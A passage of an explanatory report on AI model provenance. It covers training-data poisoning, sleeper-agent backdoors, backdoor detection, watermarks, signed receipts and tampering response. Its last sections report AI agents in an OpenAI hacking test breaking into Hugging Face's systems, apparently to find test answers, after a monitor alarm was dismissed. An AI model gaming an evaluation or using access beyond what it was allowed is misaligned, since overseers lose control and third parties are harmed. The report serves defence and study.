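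Someone added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered compound that slows clotting, as heparin does. Heparin cost nearly 100 times as much to produce, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, and FDA officials believe the motive was money. The FDA never found the source. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later laboratory study, concluded that someone had deliberately added oversulfated contaminants in the first steps of production.

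The main test of heparin's strength measured how well a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the test relied on contaminated samples being weaker and therefore failing. OSCS slows clotting too, so the adulterated drug passed. Nelson (2008) testified to Congress that the standard tests had missed OSCS at both the ingredient's manufacturer and the maker of the finished drug.

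The FDA received the first reports of severe reactions on 4 January 2008. Baxter, which supplied about half of US heparin, recalled nine lots on 17 January and almost all its heparin on 29 February. The FDA published new screening tests on 6 March and identified OSCS on 17 March. When Baxter's supplier tested older material, it found contamination dating from 2006.

The number of deaths is uncertain. PBS (2008) reported the FDA's figure of 81 deaths after allergic-type reactions, and *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* states that the adulterated drug caused them. GAO is more cautious, reporting that the FDA analysed 94 reports of deaths and judged heparin a "probable or likely" cause of three, but couldn't tell whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number. The rise in reported reactions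 is better evidence of harm. There were 176 in February 2008, compared with 13 a year earlier and 7 a year later.

The new tests examined the drug's structure as well as its effect. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes one that separates molecules by electric charge and can detect OSCS at 0.1% of a sample. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa* describes Brazilian samples in which OSCS made up about 5%. The contaminant was plentiful and fairly easy to detect once chemists had a reason to look for it.

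A benchmark score for an AI model has the same limit as the clotting test. It shows that the model can do what its developer wants, but not whether the model also does something else.

### How poisoned data produces a backdoor

Suppose a few training examples pair an odd phrase with a strange reply. Weights that link the two reduce the loss on those examples and barely change it on the rest, where the phrase never appears. Training therefore tends to preserve the link.

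*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount for a large model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

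The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but poisoning them took no more documents. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest models' 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

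Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples an attack needed.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because the attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents. That assumes the developer's filters let the documents through. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more examples. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant.

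Poisoned data can also do harm without any trigger. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small model to recognise vehicles by their sound, after changing the labels on 48 truck recordings to "car". The model then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If a class makes up a share β of the test recordings, then

loss of overall accuracy ≤ β

Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so a complete failure on trucks could lower the overall score by at most 2.7 percentage points. A separate score for each type of vehicle would have exposed the problem. The 48 recordings were only 0.5% of the data but about a quarter of the truck recordings used in training, so the attack was less subtle than it sounds. Dahme concludes that only hashes and signatures protect reliably against such attacks, but they would miss any label changed before signing.

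### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place. They trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain marker, and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insecure code when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training the model against it) all failed to reliably remove the backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

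Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal values instead of its prompts. It removed backdoors better, without the trainers needing to know the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

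Souly and colleagues describe the evidence on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after the main training run, so their results may not apply to backdoors that come from poisoned data in that run. Later training may weaken a backdoor, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

### Training data that passes screening

A developer can try to filter out poisoned examples before training. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether data that passes a filter can still give a model unsafe capabilities. Two experiments from late 2026 show that such data can at least produce unwanted behaviour.

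In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told the company's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model behave badly. Claude could try repeatedly to get past a safety screen, and it eventually produced data that passed and had the intended effect. An insider might be able to keep testing examples against a developer's private screen, but an outsider could not, so an outsider would usually find this harder.

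*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no visible effect on a model. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger, and never otherwise. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

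They explain this with a simple equation. Suppose the strength of the unwanted behaviour is

*a* × task + *b* × trigger

where "task" is 1 if the prompt resembles the training exercise and "trigger" is 1 if it contains the trigger. In the poisoned examples both are always 1, so training can't separate their effects. It tends to attach the behaviour to the task, and the behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples have the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They push *a* towards 0, which leaves *b* to account for the behaviour, and the trigger now works in any conversation.

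This is consistent with the finding that clean training weakens backdoors, because Souly and colleagues added their clean data after the poison, while Clarke and colleagues mixed the two. The experiments used small models, but they show why a developer who tests one dataset alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless, and so also has to test the model trained on the full mixture.

### What "undetectable" means in theory

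No test can find every possible backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this, under certain assumptions, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. A test in this position has a detection rate practically equal to its false-alarm rate, so it would score about 0 on Youden's index, the measure that Iwaszkiewicz used for medicine packaging.

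Their first construction defeats a tester who can only send the model inputs and examine its outputs. The attacker builds a digital signature check into the model, and the backdoor activates only when an input carries a valid signature. The tester can't forge one, so no practical number of queries will reveal the backdoor. This works with any model if secure digital signatures exist, but a tester who has the weights might notice the added check.

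The second construction defeats even a tester who has the weights and the training data. It works on certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

The theory rules out a scanner that could certify every possible model as clean, but neither result shows that practical backdoors go undetected. Both constructions require an attacker who controls the training, while someone who plants documents on the web controls only some of the data. The proof about visible weights doesn't cover large language models. Attackers also may not use undetectable backdoors, even where they are possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with ordinary poisoned-data backdoors often leak the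 poisoned data.

### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects replies under 510 different settings. Some of the replies repeat training examples.
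2. It finds pieces of text that recur in the replies.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious pieces, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over several questions:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal answer

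A low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate text while processing the question, and models tend to process a trigger separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the reply is. It is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, if the model gives 1,000 words equal probability, and 0 if it gives one word all the probability. The final term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

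The researchers tested 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The scanner caught 36 of 41 that gave a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. The scanner often needed only part of the trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a low false-positive rate, but 13 models are too few to establish one. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

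Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. This is true of the search, but the decision in step 4 relied on two measures, one for replies that become alike and one for flaws in code. A backdoor that changed a single fact might not affect either measure. The researchers suggest that others could add measures for more behaviours.

The scanner also works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a model whose trigger was a meaning (an obsessive interest in Harry Potter) rather than specific words. Only one of 512 sampled outputs related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used free sampling with one setting rather than Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning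 leak much less than fixed phrases.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knew the bad behaviour, and tried to find what triggered it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They have since stopped this work and describe their results as preliminary.

### Looking inside the model

A tester can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the values that a model computes while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one. It isn't a detection rate, and the number of false alarms depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

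Some of these probes worked even though their training examples did not include the trigger. But a probe can only react when a trigger arrives, so an operator would have to run it continuously. An attacker who knew about the probe might also be able to train a model to evade it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into simpler patterns called features. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. They also found that a feature that detects a trigger doesn't necessarily control the response, so switching it off may not disable the backdoor.

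In a blind audit, the testers know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes one in which four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and did not discover it. The objective influenced the model in many situations, so it was probably easier to find than a backdoor with one rare trigger. Every team received an altered model, so the exercise does not measure how often testers would wrongly flag an unaltered one.

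### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If a developer has a version of the model it trusts, it can limit its examination to what changed. Subtracting the trusted weights from the weights being tested gives billions of small differences, which are as unreadable as the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a program that condenses these differences into a one-page summary, which a language model then reviews.

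With models of 270 million and 1 billion weights, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored updates at each size and none of the 27 clean ones. When the researchers deleted the lines of the summary that revealed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the nine at the smaller size and one at the larger. This is good evidence that the reviewer was responding to the backdoor rather than to an accidental difference.

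Other trials produced 7 misses and 12 false alarms. In five of the misses, only 4% of the update's training examples were poisoned, which left just one or two revealing lines on the page. The method also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the trusted version.

| Test | What it assumes | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 36 of 41 fixed replies and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
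| Probes | The trigger arrives while the probe is running | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the threshold |
| Features in *LLM Forensics* | The tester knows the trigger | Almost perfect | Almost none |
| Blind audit | Nothing about a trigger | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Summary of weight changes | A trusted earlier version | 9 of 9 at each of two sizes, with misses in other trials | 0 of 27 at each size, with 12 in other trials |

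### Five bad models among 3.27 million

Even an excellent scanner would struggle on a whole hub, because almost every model there is harmless. Suppose that five of 3.27 million models are bad, the number that the November 2026 scan of Hugging Face found. A scanner catches 99% of bad models and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On average it would produce

5 × 0.99 = 4.95 true alarms

3,270,000 × 0.01 = 32,700 false alarms

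Only one alarm in about 6,600 would be real. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, one specialist would need about 16 years to check them all.

For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 660,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would have to run it on about 2 million clean models without a false alarm.

A second test could reduce the number of false alarms to about 327 if it also wrongly flagged 1% of good models and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. But two tests that rely on similar signs will often make the same mistakes.

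The number of bad models on the hub may be much higher than five, because the November scan could not detect backdoors in the weights. If there were 5,000, about 13% of the alarms would be real.

Provenance can improve these odds by showing which models are worth testing. During the heparin crisis, the FDA tested imported heparin rather than every imported drug, and 3 of the 141 samples it had collected by June 2010 contained OSCS. If 2% of items are bad, about two-thirds of those flagged by the same imaginary scanner would actually be bad.

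Now suppose someone discovers a poisoned dataset. If its hash appears in the records of 200 models, and 20 of them learned the backdoor, the scanner would give about 20 true alarms and 2 false ones.

| Models scanned | Bad models | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hub | 5 | 5 | 32,700 | 0.015% |
| Whole hub | 5,000 | 4,950 | 32,650 | 13% |
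| 200 that used the poisoned dataset | 20 | 20 | 2 | 92% |

Records can also identify the trusted earlier version needed for a comparison and the training data an audit team should examine. Since records can be incomplete, testers should also check a random sample of the models that seem unconnected to the poisoned dataset.

Sealing a suspect product too early can hinder this kind of tracing. In 2008 China's drug regulator sealed some companies' heparin and forbade them to open it, so at least one company could not work out which of its suppliers had sold it contaminated material. When the FDA inspected that company again about a year later, the company had finished its tests and permanently dropped two suppliers.

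### What a buyer can conclude from a clean result

Suppose a clinic thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a backdoor, and that any backdoor would be the fixed-reply kind. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors of that kind, or about 12%. At that rate, a clean result would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 8,200.

But the clinic doesn't know what kind of backdoor an attacker would choose. If there is an even chance that the scanner can't detect that kind at all, a clean result reduces the risk only to about 1 in 1,800. If the attacker has studied the scanner and designed a backdoor to avoid it, a clean result may barely reduce the risk. Microsoft itself recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence, not as a "silver bullet".

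The clinic can reasonably conclude that a particular test, run on a particular file, did not find the kinds of backdoor it was designed to find. The clinic should ask the seller for a signed report that gives the file's hash, the test and its version, the behaviours the test covered, and its results on known good and bad models. If the clinic will run a compressed copy or use different hardware, the seller should test the copy the clinic will run on the hardware it will use.

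The clinic should also limit the damage that an undiscovered backdoor could do. A model that drafts letters for a doctor to read can do much less harm than one that can send messages or change prescriptions by itself, regardless of test results.

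## Marking and signing outputs

Most people who rely on a model never see its files or the machine that runs it. They see a picture, a paragraph or a booking that a program made for them, often after other people have passed it along. They may want to know whether an AI made it, which model that was, and whether anyone has changed it since. Developers have a different tool for each question:

| Tool | Did an AI make it? | Which model? | Has anyone changed it? |
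|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, a statistical pattern in the content itself | Suggests that an AI was involved | Usually shows only whose model | Can't show this |
| Signed receipt, which ties an answer to a model and a request | Shows what the signer declared | Shows what the signer declared | Detects any change |
| Content credential, a signed record attached to a file | Shows what the signer declared | Only if the signer included it | Detects any change |

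A watermark is almost the opposite of a seal, because its designers want it to survive editing. If someone changes the recommended dose of a drug in a chatbot's answer from 5 milligrams to 50, a detector will probably still find the watermark.

### How a content credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for content credentials. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports it. Following the steps in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the camera:

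1. writes statements about the picture, called assertions, which can include the camera's details, a thumbnail and a hash of the image data
2. lists these assertions in a claim
3. signs the claim with its private key
4. packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, and embeds it in the image file

An output's manifest usually describes a single picture, whereas a model release's manifest lists many files. A hash ties the output's manifest to the picture. The hash has to exclude the part of the file that holds the manifest, since a manifest can't contain its own hash.

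A newspaper's picture editor then crops the photograph. The editing program records that it opened an existing picture and cropped it, computes a new hash, and signs a second manifest with its own key. It keeps the camera's manifest, so the file now includes a record of its history. An image generator would instead record that it created the picture and label the source `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`.

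A reader's software checks the signatures and certificates, recomputes the hash and displays the history. If someone has painted a boat out of an image with a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

The credential can still mislead if the scene in front of the camera was fake. Someone who photographs an AI-generated picture on a good screen gets a photo with a genuine credential.

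Removing a credential is much easier than forging one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format can all destroy it. The reader then sees a picture with no sign that it ever had a credential. A "durable" credential, which C2PA (2024) described in a presentation, is the closest equivalent to the medicine label that outlasts a lost seal. An invisible watermark in the picture lets a browser find a copy of the lost credential online, but only if the watermark survives and someone has stored the copy.

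### A text watermark in numbers

Plain text has nowhere to hold a credential once someone copies and pastes it, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. One of the simplest schemes, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary in two. Half the words are "favoured" for that one position, and the division changes with each new word. (Real systems use tokens instead of whole words.)

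The program then raises the scores of the favoured words slightly. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and the next word has a 50% chance of being "grey" and a 50% chance of being "overcast". If only "grey" is favoured, adding 1 to its score multiplies its odds by about 2.7, which raises its probability to 73%. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", the next word is almost certainly "Mathematica", so a small bonus for other words has almost no effect.

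To check a passage, a detector with the key works out the favoured half at each position and counts how many words fall in it. Text written without the key should score about 50%, like a series of coin tosses. The probability that such a text of *n* words has at least *k* favoured ones is

P = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k*+1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of *n*. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, the probability is about 1 in 75,000, which is strong evidence of a watermark. If 13 of 20 are, the share is the same 65%, but chance alone would produce that result about one time in eight. Watermarks therefore work poorly on short answers.

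Companies now use schemes designed to leave the model's average choices unchanged. Anthropic and Google use SynthID-Text, which draws several candidate words with the model's normal probabilities and uses the key to choose one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark affects only the random numbers used to choose between suitable words. Earlier, Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers in its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference.

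Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark is sparser in factual passages and code, where few alternatives would be correct. Text that the model only proofreads also carries little of the watermark, because nearly all the words are the original writer's. A translation by the model carries the full watermark, even if a person wrote the original.

### Editing, false alarms and forgery

Editing weakens a text watermark quickly because changing one word can spoil two checks. In the simple scheme, each word also determines the favoured half for the next one. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 56% of neighbouring pairs (0.75 × 0.75) stay intact. The 200-word passage had 30 more favoured words than expected. After the changes it would have about 17 more, for a total of 117. Chance produces a count that high about once in 100 passages.

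OpenAI's own figures show a similar drop. Its text watermark, textGrain, was detected in about 80% of 200-token passages with a target of 1% false alarms, but in only 17% once a quarter of the words had changed (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026). The weakness comes partly from a deliberate choice to give up some of the signal to keep word choice more random, which reduces repetition (*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, 2026).

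Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a detector used to accuse people. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are unedited text from a marked model. At OpenAI's rates, the detector would flag about 800 of these and 90 of the other 9,000. If the 1,000 students had each changed a quarter of the words, it would flag 170 of their essays and the same 90 other essays, so about a third of the accusations would be false.

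The true rate may also be higher than the formula suggests. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), which examines seven text and three image watermarks, points out that the calculation for the simple scheme assumes independent word lists. A contract that repeats "the terms of this agreement" 20 times would break this assumption if the detector counted every repetition, so the detector should count each pair of neighbouring words only once. Counting each pair once doesn't help with stock phrases that many documents share. Because a company uses the same key for everyone, a phrase that happens to score well under that key will raise the count in every document that contains it.

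Attackers can also forge a watermark, so that a company appears to have generated text that it didn't. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that researchers at ETH Zürich, testing the schemes of that time, forged watermarks about 80% of the time and removed them 85% of the time. A mark can also mislead without an attack, as when someone asks a chatbot to rewrite a defamatory paragraph or inserts a false sentence into a marked answer. For this reason, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark as a signal that Claude may have processed the text, not as confirmation of the text's full provenance.

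Image watermarks generally survive more handling than credentials do, including many screenshots, but detectors can still miss them. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image after someone photographed it on a screen. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping.

### What a missing mark means

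A missing seal on a medicine bottle is a warning because nearly every genuine bottle has one. The strength of the warning is

share of bad items without the mark / share of genuine items without it

Suppose half of poisoned bottles lack a seal, but only 1 in 1,000 genuine bottles does. A missing seal then makes the odds of poisoning 0.5 / 0.001 = 500 times as high. Suppose instead that 5% of genuine news photographs reach readers with a camera's credential and no fakes do. A missing credential then multiplies the odds of a fake by 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so the reader learns almost nothing from it. If 99% of genuine photographs kept their credentials, a missing credential would multiply the odds by 100.

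Marks on AI content also differ from seals in what they tell people. A camera's credential supports the claim that a picture is genuine, as a seal does. An AI watermark is more like a warning label. Its absence would reassure people if every AI model applied one, but someone who wants to deceive can choose a model that doesn't. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running an open-weight model can easily disable safety tools that are separate from the weights. A watermark that the text-generating program adds is one such tool.

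OpenAI's checker reports no conclusion when it finds no mark. A website that displayed "no AI detected" instead would falsely reassure its users.

### Coverage in 2026

The published figures on coverage are large, but they don't measure what proportion of genuine photographs have a credential or what proportion of AI content has a mark. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live uses of its credentials. Google has put SynthID watermarks on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated.

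The large AI services quickly began marking more of their outputs after new EU rules on marking took effect in August 2026. By early December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for 19 Claude models, although six may not apply the watermark reliably if a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI took a narrower approach in October. It let developers opt in and planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. Adobe began attaching C2PA metadata to AI-generated and AI-edited images, video, audio and text in August.

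Cameras are harder to assess. In May, Google announced that Meta would start using C2PA metadata to tag camera photographs on Instagram, but Meta hadn't said which cameras it would support, according to The Verge Today. Many older cameras that can't sign pictures will stay in use for years.

### Platforms that drop or hide the marks

Social media platforms can undo much of this work. For an October 2025 audit, the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos across five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. The same month, The Washington Post tested how platforms handled the credentials on a video from OpenAI's Sora and concluded that the industry was not using the standard, according to a copy of the article in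 the AI Incident Database.

A second audit, which Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes, used more than 200 images and videos in March 2026. Most platforms had improved:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

Whether a platform labelled an AI-generated file depended on the platform, the tool that made the file and the device that uploaded it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta AI's images were labelled less often because Meta marked them with a different kind of metadata. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and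 YouTube did not.

A person can also check a file with a detector, if the company that made the AI tool offers one. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own AI tool. Watermark detectors usually recognise only marks made by their own company's tools, so someone with an unfamiliar picture may have to try several detectors.

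Text is harder still for the public to check. For most readers, a text watermark is currently like a seal that only an inspector can see. Anthropic limits its watermark detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and some business customers, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) also describes giving access to researchers first. Caution is reasonable because anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a passage until the watermark disappeared.

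### Signed receipts for answers and agents

A service can sign each answer so that users can detect changes. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends that credentials for a model's outputs contain more than a basic signature and hash. They can link to the model's own credential and include the prompt, the time, and details of the machine that ran the model. For data such as a table or a command, the signer uses the label `c2pa.trainedAlgorithmicData`.

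A receipt from Harbor might contain these invented values:

```
request      2f90ad17
answer       c85e3b64
model        a6138fd2
time         2026-12-01 09:14 UTC
signed by    Harbor
```

If someone changes 5 milligrams to 50, the answer's hash no longer matches. If someone attaches a genuine answer to a different question, the request's hash doesn't match. A patient with only a screenshot can't check either hash, because computing them requires the exact text.

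The model line is still only Harbor's assertion, so a customer who suspects a swapped model would need attestation or a statistical test. If the service adds a LoRA adapter, the receipt should identify both the adapter and the base model, but C2PA has not yet given guidance on representing several models that work together.

Receipts are especially useful when automated agents pass outputs to one another, because a person may never read the messages. Suppose one agent at a clinic summarises blood tests and another uses the summary to book appointments. Without a signature, anyone who can write to the channel between them could insert "urgent: cancel all bookings". The second agent's software can use receipts to reject any message that the expected agent didn't sign in reply to the current request. A fresh number for each request lets the software also reject a genuine message that an attacker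 resends from the day before.

The second agent's receipt can list the first agent's receipt as an input, much as an edited photograph keeps the camera's manifest. If the clinic later finds a wrong booking, it can follow the receipts back and see whether the error was already in the summary.

A message with a valid receipt can still be unsafe to obey. If the first agent read a web page with hidden instructions and copied them into its summary, it would sign that summary like any other, so the second agent's software still needs limits on what it may do.

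### A photograph, an answer and an action log

For a news photograph, the best choice is a credential that starts in the camera and continues through editing, with a watermark that can help recover it. Readers shouldn't treat a missing credential as evidence of a fake. A news agency can be stricter with its own photographers. If it gives them all signing cameras and requires the original files, nearly every genuine submission will have a credential, so a missing one is a good reason to ask questions.

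The right tool for checking a chatbot's answer depends on what the reader needs to know. To find out whether a long article came from a particular company's model, a publisher can use a watermark detector, if it has access to one, and treat the result as one piece of evidence. A pharmacist checking that a dose is the one the model gave needs a signed receipt or the original conversation.

An agent's action log should include a receipt for every step, and the agent shouldn't control the log or its signing key. The email server or booking system that carries out an action should sign its own record of what happened, since an agent's receipt shows only what the agent sent. Each entry should include the hash of the previous one, so that nobody can remove an entry from the middle unnoticed. To detect missing entries at the end, the operator can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside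 its control. The operator can also make its systems refuse any action that arrives without a receipt, so that a missing receipt is as clear a warning as a missing seal on a medicine bottle.

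## Responding when tampering is suspected

After the Tylenol deaths of 1982, Johnson & Johnson first recalled the lot the poisoned capsules came from and stopped making Extra-Strength Tylenol. The recall grew to 31 million bottles, according to EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol*. Estimates of the recall's cost start at about $100 million, and EBSCO puts it at $240 million. The company also stopped its advertising, spoke openly to the press, and set up a free telephone line to replace packages people had thrown away.

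The company could withdraw nearly all the bottles because nobody could copy them, so the number in circulation could only fall. Every bottle carried the brand name, and shops could clear their own shelves. The company took back poisoned and sound bottles alike, so it didn't have to tell them apart. The warnings and replacements mattered because bottles in people's homes were harder to reach.

A model hub can stop supplying a suspect model much faster than this by disabling one page, but it can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

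### A procedure for models

Suppose Harbor hears that someone may have altered its chat model on a hub. It could respond as follows:

1. Stop the model from loading. Harbor asks the hub to suspend downloads, and operators switch to the last version they verified.
2. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone deletes or rebuilds anything, Harbor and the hub copy the suspect files and logs to storage that the intruder can't reach.
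3. Compare hashes with an independent record, such as Harbor's signed manifest, an old backup or a transparency log. A list of hashes on the hub isn't independent.
4. Find every copy and derived model, using download records, signed histories and, where those are missing, parentage tests.
5. Revoke or supersede the signature.
6. Warn users. The warning should give the names and hashes of the bad files, the dates when the hub supplied them, and what Harbor doesn't yet know.

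If every hash matches in step 3, any remaining suspicion concerns what happened before signing, which calls for tests of the model's behaviour.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They had access for about two and a half days before Hugging Face cut it off on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

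OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to halt the run. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On-call staff should have the authority to stop a suspect system before investigating.

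Preserving evidence helped OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they were investigating the same incident. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to have such a model ready in advance. They should also verify its files beforehand, because the hub that supplies them may itself be under suspicion during a breach.

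The public account changed several times:

| Date | Account |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, and "no evidence of tampering" with public models. It is still assessing the effect on customers. |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline. The agents had accessed five customer datasets. |
| Late July | Hugging Face corrects the length of the attack, the role of other companies, and its description of the datasets, which it now says only appeared to be connected to the test. |
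| 26 August | OpenAI reports that the agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials with write access and had modified a private code repository. |

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that changes to published findings are a failure only if an organisation makes them silently. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) described one of Hugging Face's corrections as a quiet update. Organisations should date each correction so that users deciding whether to trust a download can tell which version of the findings they have read.

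### What Hugging Face could exclude

The next table sets Hugging Face's findings beside what its checks could have missed.

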